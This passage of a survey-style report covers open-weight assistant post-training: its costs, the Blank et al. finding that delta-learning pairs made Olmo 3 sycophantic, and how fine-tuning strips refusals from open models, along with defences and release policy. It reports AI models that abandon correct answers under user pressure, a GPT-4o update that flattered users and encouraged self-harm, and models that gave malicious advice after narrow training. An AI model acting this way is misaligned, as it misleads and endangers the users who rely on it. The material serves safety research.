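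Arena-Hard v2 compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picks the winner. During RLHF, Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other tracked tests changed by at most 1.3 points. A short RLHF stage can therefore still improve chat considerably without an obvious loss of other abilities. The creative writing score remained below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the assistant that the base model's developers built from the same base.

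GLM-4.5-Air is also a good comparison for the whole recipe, because it and Rufus-Air differ only in post-training. Rufus-Air scored higher on every other test, by 76.9 to 33.6 on IFBench and 65.6 to 50.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. Amazon ran both sets of tests itself.

### What people still contribute

None of these recipes asks people to compare new answers in the way that OpenAI's contractors did.

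| Recipe | Source of the answers | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI's models | About 40 contractors |
| Tülu 3 | A pool of models, including its own SFT model | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, delta pairs | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | None: the larger model always wins |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, judged pairs | A pool of 23 models | GPT-4.1 |
| Rufus-Air, RLHF stage | The model in training | An open reward model |

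People still write many of the prompts. Rufus-Air's last stage uses prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote in 2022, but it does not use the workers' choices between answers, which were the human feedback in the original project.

Older human judgements also reach the new models indirectly. OpenAI trained its assistants with human feedback before anyone used them as judges, and Skywork's developers combined human and AI judgements in the data for their reward model. The Qwen models used in delta learning had already been trained as assistants, so preferring the larger one's responses passes on whatever its developers taught it. It is therefore hard to say whose preferences the feedback now represents.

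This loses little for mathematics and code, where a correct answer does not depend on who checks it, but for open-ended chat it leaves unclear whether people prefer the results. A model trained Rufus-Air's last stage and another, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the result, so the 14-point gain in creative writing shows only that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers the new stories. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. People agree with one another about as often, but one model's biases are consistent, so they add up over hundreds of thousands of comparisons, whereas the biases of many different people would partly cancel out.

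### Who can run, change or train an assistant

An open assistant can give several kinds of access, of which running the model is the cheapest. At two bytes per parameter, Tülu 3 8B takes up 16 GB and fits on a good consumer graphics card, while Olmo 3 32B takes up 64 GB and fits on one data-centre GPU. The 405B version of Tülu 3 takes up 810 GB and needs at least eleven data-centre GPUs, so few people can run it on their own hardware, even though its parameters are free to download.

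Changing an assistant takes more computation, but a university group or a small company can afford to change the smaller models. The costs in the table are based on the times that the three teams report and the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume for an NVIDIA H100, $2 an hour. Rufus-Air used the newer H200, which probably costs more.

| Training run | GPUs | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
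| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 8 | 10 hours | $160 |
| Tülu 3 8B, verifiable rewards | 8 | 65 hours | $1,000 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 64 | 19 hours | $2,400 |
| Tülu 3 70B, verifiable rewards | 48 | 60 hours | $5,800 |
| Tülu 3 405B, verifiable rewards | 256 | 46 hours | $24,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extra reinforcement learning | 224 | 21 days | $226,000 |
| Rufus-Air, SFT | 512 | 13 days | $320,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, from pretraining to the first release | 1,024 | 56 days | $2.75 million |

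For the 8B Tülu model, GPT-4o's ratings cost about 60 times as much as the DPO run that used them. Delta learning avoids these ratings, which removes the largest expense for a small team, and it needs only about 6% as much computation to generate the answers. People who want to remove an assistant's safety training can also take advantage of these low prices.

Most groups still can't train an assistant from scratch. The $2.75 million figure for Olmo 3 excludes salaries and most of the research behind the recipe, which the institute did on models with 7B parameters or fewer. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days, partly because the team had to repeat stages with different settings.

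Training agents has costs beyond GPU time. Each attempt by Rufus-Air's coding agent needs its own isolated computer, and maintaining a service that can run about 10,000 of these computers at once costs Amazon around $10,000 a month. Reinforcement learning used 64 to 256 GPUs, depending on the stage. The recipe is public, but following all of it takes the resources of a well-funded company or institute.

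Licences can restrict access further. One of the 17 data sets used for Rufus-Air's SFT is licensed for research only, so a company using the recipe for a product would have to replace that data set.

On the Tülu 3 team's tests, their 405B model, built with a public recipe, averaged 80.7, close to the 81.6 of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading closed assistant at the time. Closed models have since improved, and in December 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind them. The models whose recipes are public in the most detail also trail the best open-weight models. For example, Rufus-Air scored 75.6 on GPQA and 37.1 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5 scored 86.6 and 63.8. The two developers ran BrowseComp with different tools, which can change the score by ten points or more.

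### Tracing a fault to its source

A fully open model also lets outsiders trace the source of a behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced a fault in Olmo 3 to delta learning.

Researchers asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study could answer correctly. They then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left the rate about the same.

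Because the institute had released the SFT model and the preference data, the researchers could rerun the DPO stage on parts of the data. Training on the delta pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged produced less than half of the original increase. When the researchers swapped the labels on the delta pairs, so that the 0.6B model's answers were always the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

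Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn, and none shows an assistant giving in to a user who is wrong. When just one of the two answers accepted a user's false claim, that answer was chosen only about 11% of the time. Judging by these figures, the data should have taught the model to resist false claims.

The likely source is the difference between the two teachers. Qwen3-32B gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO pushes the student towards whatever the preferred teacher is more likely to write than the other one, much as it did with the headings, and this seems to include faint habits of wording that go along with sycophancy. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on different pairs of teachers and compared each student's rate of giving in with

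$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the preferred and rejected teachers. This one number accounted for 76% of the variation between students. It could partly stand in for other differences, since larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic. But the effect did not depend on DPO's exact formula. Six other methods that train on a contrast produced at least as much sycophancy, while SFT on the chosen answers alone produced much less.

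The researchers used a published method for finding harmful training examples and removed the 60,000 pairs it ranked as most responsible, but this had little effect. About 75,000 random delta pairs were enough to reproduce the full increase, so the cause must be spread thinly over the whole set, and a developer who read the data, or had a model read it, would have found nothing to delete.

Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge pick answers from a large pool. Either would make delta learning more expensive. Two models far enough apart in ability to make a useful pair will often differ in sycophancy too, so suitable pairs would be harder to find, and using a judge would bring back the cost of labelling.

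The study covers only 7B and 8B students and one kind of factual question, so the effect on larger assistants and ordinary conversation is unknown. The effect did carry over to Tülu 3. The official 8B model became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, but when the researchers had the two Qwen3 models write new answers to the same prompts, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled. They could not compare that result with the sycophancy of Tülu 3's original teachers because the public data does not record which model wrote each answer.

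## How safe open assistants are once anyone can change them

Other people can use the same access that let Blank and colleagues trace a fault in Olmo 3 to remove behaviour its developers trained into it. An assistant that refuses dangerous requests at release may comply with them a week later if someone else retrains it. Its safety depends on how it behaves as released, whether that behaviour survives further training, and what the developer can still do once other people have copies. The safety scores in release papers cover only the first of these.

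### Safety on the day of release

Open developers teach refusals largely through examples. Lambert and colleagues included 110,983 safety prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data, about 12% of the total. Most come from two sets of 50,000 each, which mix harmful requests, some of them disguised, with harmless ones. The rest are requests that an assistant should decline or question for other reasons, such as leaving out necessary information or treating the model as a person. GPT-4o wrote new answers for one of the large sets, so Tülu 3 learned part of what to refuse from an OpenAI model.

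The table gives average scores on six safety tests, where higher is safer.

| Size class | Tülu 3 | Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant | Another open-weight assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 85.5 | 75.2 | 75.0 (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
| 70B | 88.3 | 76.5 | 87.0 (Qwen 2.5 72B) |
| 405B | 86.7 | 86.8 | 72.2 (DeepSeek-V3) |

Closed models from the same period scored in a similar range: 69.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 84.9 for GPT-4o mini, 90.9 for GPT-4o and 91.8 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An open recipe can therefore produce an assistant that behaves about as safely at release as many closed ones. Post-training makes a large difference. Hermes 3 405B, which another group built on the same Llama base model as Tülu 3 405B, scored only 65.8. Tülu 3's scores did not vary consistently with model size, which fits the mixed evidence on how size affects resistance to misuse.

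Later training stages can weaken refusals even when nobody is trying to remove them. The 8B model's safety score dropped during DPO, then lost another 1.7 points when the team trained it on verifiable rewards. Those rewards covered mathematics and following precise instructions, so nothing in that stage reinforced refusals. The 405B model's score fell from 87.7 after SFT to 85.5 after DPO, then partly recovered.

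Olmo 3 Think 7B, by contrast, became safer with each stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues report that it resisted 67.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, after SFT, 72.7% after DPO and 75.4% after reinforcement learning. It did not improve by refusing everything, since its accuracy stayed near 91% on XSTest, which checks that a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. The final model still failed on about a quarter of the HarmBench requests. Six comparison models resisted between 20% and 82% of them.

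All of these scores probably make the models look safer than they are. Lambert and colleagues held back unseen tests for every other skill but not for safety, so it is unclear how far they fitted the recipe to the safety tests they reported. They deleted training prompts that overlapped with the tests, but two collections, WildJailbreak and WildGuard, supplied both training and test prompts. Real attackers won't limit themselves to the kinds of requests the models were trained on. Results also depend on the method of attack. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), one standard attack succeeded 12% of the time against an 8B Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning, and another succeeded 42%.

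Some safety averages also mix behaviour with knowledge. The average that Ettinger and colleagues describe counts wrong answers on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, as a sign of safety. If two models refuse the same requests, the one with more of this knowledge scores lower. This makes sense for a model that strangers will retrain, because they can remove its refusals and keep its knowledge, but it is an odd way to measure good behaviour.

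### How easily further training undoes it

Anyone who has a model's parameters can keep training it, and very little training is enough to make an assistant stop refusing harmful requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers undid a chat model's safety training for less than a dollar. The UK AI Security Institute found that removing such safeguards takes minutes.

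Many people who want an assistant without refusals don't have to retrain one themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They add that enough retraining will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the job burdensome.

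Safety training can also fail by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, harmless data sets can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their warning carries some weight because Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, makes the GLM models and has an interest in open release.

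Suppose a careers service fine-tunes an open assistant on its own records of good advice. These records contain no dangerous requests, so they include no examples of refusing one. OpenAI's alignment tax may have had a similar cause. The service would probably notice if the advice got worse, but it might never test whether the assistant had become more willing to help with a crime.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe models that gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming after researchers trained them to write insecure code.

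*Follow the Gradient* offers a partial remedy for the accidental kind of damage by tracing the loss of safety to particular training examples and removing them. Four models trained on the filtered data set, called SafeTulu, all resisted attacks better than models trained on the full data. Three had between 1B and 1.7B parameters and one had 8B. The filtering did not noticeably reduce ability. A small Llama model scored 32.6% on GSM8K with SafeTulu and 33.4% with the full data, a difference well within the noise, while an earlier filtering method had cut the score to 23.5%. The small Llama model also did not refuse harmless requests more often.

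By contrast, Blank and colleagues found that deleting suspicious examples did little to reduce Olmo 3's sycophancy. Weakened refusals may come from fewer and more distinctive examples than sycophancy does, although the two studies used different methods and different kinds of training. Such filtering helps only people who want to keep the model safe. A safety score applies only to the exact parameters tested, so the 85.5 for Tülu 3 8B does not apply to the careers service's version, which needs its own tests.

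### Why a developer can't repair a released model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People were downloading it more than three million times a month. If outsiders had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

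| Measure | Model that the developer hosts | Model with public parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for abuse and close accounts | The developer sees nothing when people run their own copies |
| Filters on requests and answers | They run on the developer's computers | Users can leave them out |
| Marks that identify AI-written text | The developer can add them to every answer | Users can strip them out |
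| Fixing a flaw | The new version replaces the old for everyone | Each user decides whether to update |
| Withdrawal | The developer ends the service | Existing copies go on working |

Websites that host models can still delete them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider this a significant barrier for casual users but not for motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. Deletion also doesn't remove the model from products that already contain it. Many products in the open ecosystem depend on a few base models, so the same flaw can appear in all of them at once. Attackers may also use an open model to look for weaknesses in closed models of a similar design, since nobody monitors their experiments on it.

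Developers have to do most of their safety work before releasing an open-weight model because they can do so little afterwards. Tse and colleagues argue that such a model should trigger extra precautions at a lower level of dangerous capability than a hosted one, since later controls can't make up for a mistake. As well as testing the finished assistant, developers have to assess what the model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the retrained versions stayed below the level it classes as high risk.

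Developers can also give auditors full access early, or release a model to progressively larger groups. In a staged release, they can still withdraw the model until its parameters become public. Testing before release can miss later risks, because other people will build new tools around the model for years, and these can make the same parameters more dangerous than they were in the laboratory.

### What defences achieve

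Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model and teaches the model not to share it. The alternative is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. Anyone who wants to misuse the model then has to teach it the subject, which is much harder than removing its refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested filtering harmful documents out of the training data. According to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

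The tenfold improvement is measured against weak defences, so it does not put a model beyond the reach of a well-funded group. Another team applied filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective, and Casper and colleagues say developers publish too little about their filters to allow a precise comparison. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. A filter that works on English text may also miss the same material in other languages, and the developer may discover this only after an expensive training run.

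Filtering training data seems to work best on whole fields of technical knowledge, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons. It does much less to prevent simple tendencies like writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Computer security is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders rely on largely the same knowledge, and removing it would also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

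Most open projects also face a practical obstacle, because only the group that pretrains a model can choose its pretraining data. Projects that start from somebody else's base model, as Tülu 3 and Rufus-Air did, inherit whatever that model learned in pretraining.

Researchers have tried "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose a specific ability. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update reports that a small amount of further training can reverse this. Unlearning appears to suppress knowledge more than erase it. The update concluded overall that technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature", and later evidence hasn't overturned that conclusion.

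### Evidence of actual misuse

The strongest evidence comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that people modify open models for serious harm and share the results, although these models are not chat assistants and were not trained with the recipes that open chat projects use.

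For language models, the existence of thousands of versions without safeguards is weaker evidence of misuse, because people also download them out of curiosity, to write fiction or to do research. However, Casper and colleagues cite variants built specifically for malicious tasks.

The most important recent evidence comes from attacks on computer networks. In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents look for weaknesses in a network and exploit them. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) sets out how organisations can defend themselves. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because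 these frameworks were widely available and worked with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

The frameworks were originally made for testing defences. Compared with people working without them, they search faster and more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run on many targets. However, the NCSC said the frameworks exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers no tools that a typical attacker would lack. Their activity is also conspicuous, so they are easy to detect for now, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

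This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show how much difference the open models make. The NCSC named them together with resold access to hosted models and gave no figures for either. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have bought more resold access, which depends on accounts that a provider can find and close. Nobody can shut off a copy of an open model on an attacker's own computer. The frameworks also contribute to the attacks, and they would still be available if a government restricted models.

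The *Singapore Consensus* states more broadly that powerful open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents. Nobody can calculate a reliable misuse rate from these incidents, because a company that hosts a model can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds, while misuse of a private copy comes to light only if investigators identify the model. Comparing reported cases would therefore make open models look safer than they are, while comparing how often people could misuse them would make open models look more dangerous than they are, since most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards.

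The hardware needed to run the largest open models still gives some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. This protection is shrinking. Gomes cites evidence that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in under two years, and people can now run compressed versions of newer models on home computers.

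### The arguments over release

The history of RLHF, including Blank and colleagues' work on Olmo 3, strongly supports the argument from outside scrutiny. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time. Some of this work requires access to a model's internal activations, which hosted services don't normally provide.

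The best reply is that scrutiny doesn't require public release. A company could let vetted researchers examine a model under supervision, as some developers already do with auditors before a launch. Finding a flaw in a released model also doesn't fix existing copies. But vetting gives the company a say in who criticises it, and a company is unlikely to approve every graduate student who might have found the problem in Olmo 3. The case for scrutiny is strongest for fully open models, because with only the parameters, Blank and colleagues could have measured the sycophancy but not traced it to the delta pairs.

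Another argument for open models is that they reduce dependence on a few firms and countries. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with GPUs, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large GPU clusters. For most other countries, open models are the only advanced ones they can run on their own machines, adapt to their languages and keep using if a foreign supplier cuts them off. A hospital can also use an open model without sending patients' records abroad, and defenders of computer networks can inspect one and use it on sensitive systems.

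This independence is partial, because a country that can only adapt other people's models depends on those developers continuing to pretrain and publish new base models. Hosted access, perhaps with subsidies, would give many users most of the same benefits at lower risk, but it would not protect them from being cut off, which is a government's main concern.

People who favour limits on release point out that a developer who wrongly withholds a model can release it later, but one who wrongly releases it can't take it back. Their argument doesn't require disaster to be likely, only that the second mistake is harder to correct.

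Gomes gives the most substantial answer to the case for limits. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. Researchers have undone the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and they have also undone that of the open Llama 2, so keeping parameters secret doesn't remove the weakness. Gomes also argues that limits may push people towards unsupervised channels and foreign suppliers, where authorities would see even less. He compares this to the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips from the United States within eight months.

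Closed models share the technical weakness of open ones, but their developers keep more control. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data, test the resulting model, keep its filters in place and shut the model down. OpenAI could end a customer's access to a modified GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Meta could not do that with a modified Llama 2. The smuggling evidence shows that people evade restrictions on chips, but not that the restrictions failed to reduce the total number obtained. Closed models can still escape control if someone steals their parameters. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025 but doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

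Both sides often appeal to marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. If similar models are already public, one more adds little, but small additions accumulate. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each release raises the total risk by 3%. A reviewer who compares each model only with the previous one would approve every release, yet after 20 of them the risk would be 81% higher, because $1.03^{20}\approx1.81$.

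The disagreement over releasing open models is mostly about which ones are capable enough to be dangerous. An 8B assistant that knows little of use to an attacker has large benefits when released, and banning it would prevent almost no harm. If a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the danger of being unable to withdraw it outweighs the convenience of running it on a local computer. The hard cases are in between. Cyberattack is the clearest example, because the same open model can help both the attacker and the person repairing the system.

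### Policy since 2024

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, concluded in a report on models with widely available parameters that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed warning signs and be ready to act. A year later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration went from tolerating open models to encouraging them, and treated leading American ones as a national asset.

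The NTIA's position was reasonable on the evidence of 2024, but it relied on the government noticing when the evidence changed. Since then, open models have come closer to the best closed ones, and an intelligence agency in an allied country has linked open models to a rise in attacks. Neither change settles whether the NTIA's position still holds. The NCSC advised improving defences and did not call for limits on models.

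The European Union's AI Act regulates developers partly by how much computation they use to train a model. A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise, and the provider takes on extra duties. The European Commission's guidelines use $10^{23}$ operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B on six trillion tokens took about $10^{24}$ operations, assuming six per parameter per token, so it falls between the two thresholds.

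Such thresholds suit companies that train large models but not the people who modify them. Gomes points out that, under the guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Removing safety training takes almost no computation, so the change that matters most for safety can fall below the threshold. Other laws may apply, such as a revised EU directive that makes companies deploying a modified model liable for defective products, but that will not deter somebody who modifies a model to commit a crime.

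Other governments have mostly asked for information and voluntary measures. California's SB 53 requires developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents, according to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report. In China, the standards committee TC260 recommends that developers of open models and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security.

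Gomes would rather build controls into the hardware, using chips that can prove what kind of program they are running, with oversight from an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would catch some misuse that publication rules cannot. It would also take many years, because older chips lack the feature, and it could let governments monitor lawful computing. It would do little about misuse of small models, which run on ordinary computers.

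For now the decision to release rests largely with each developer. Tse and colleagues note that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They take the thresholds in their framework from one written for AI models in general and ask developers to leave a wider margin.
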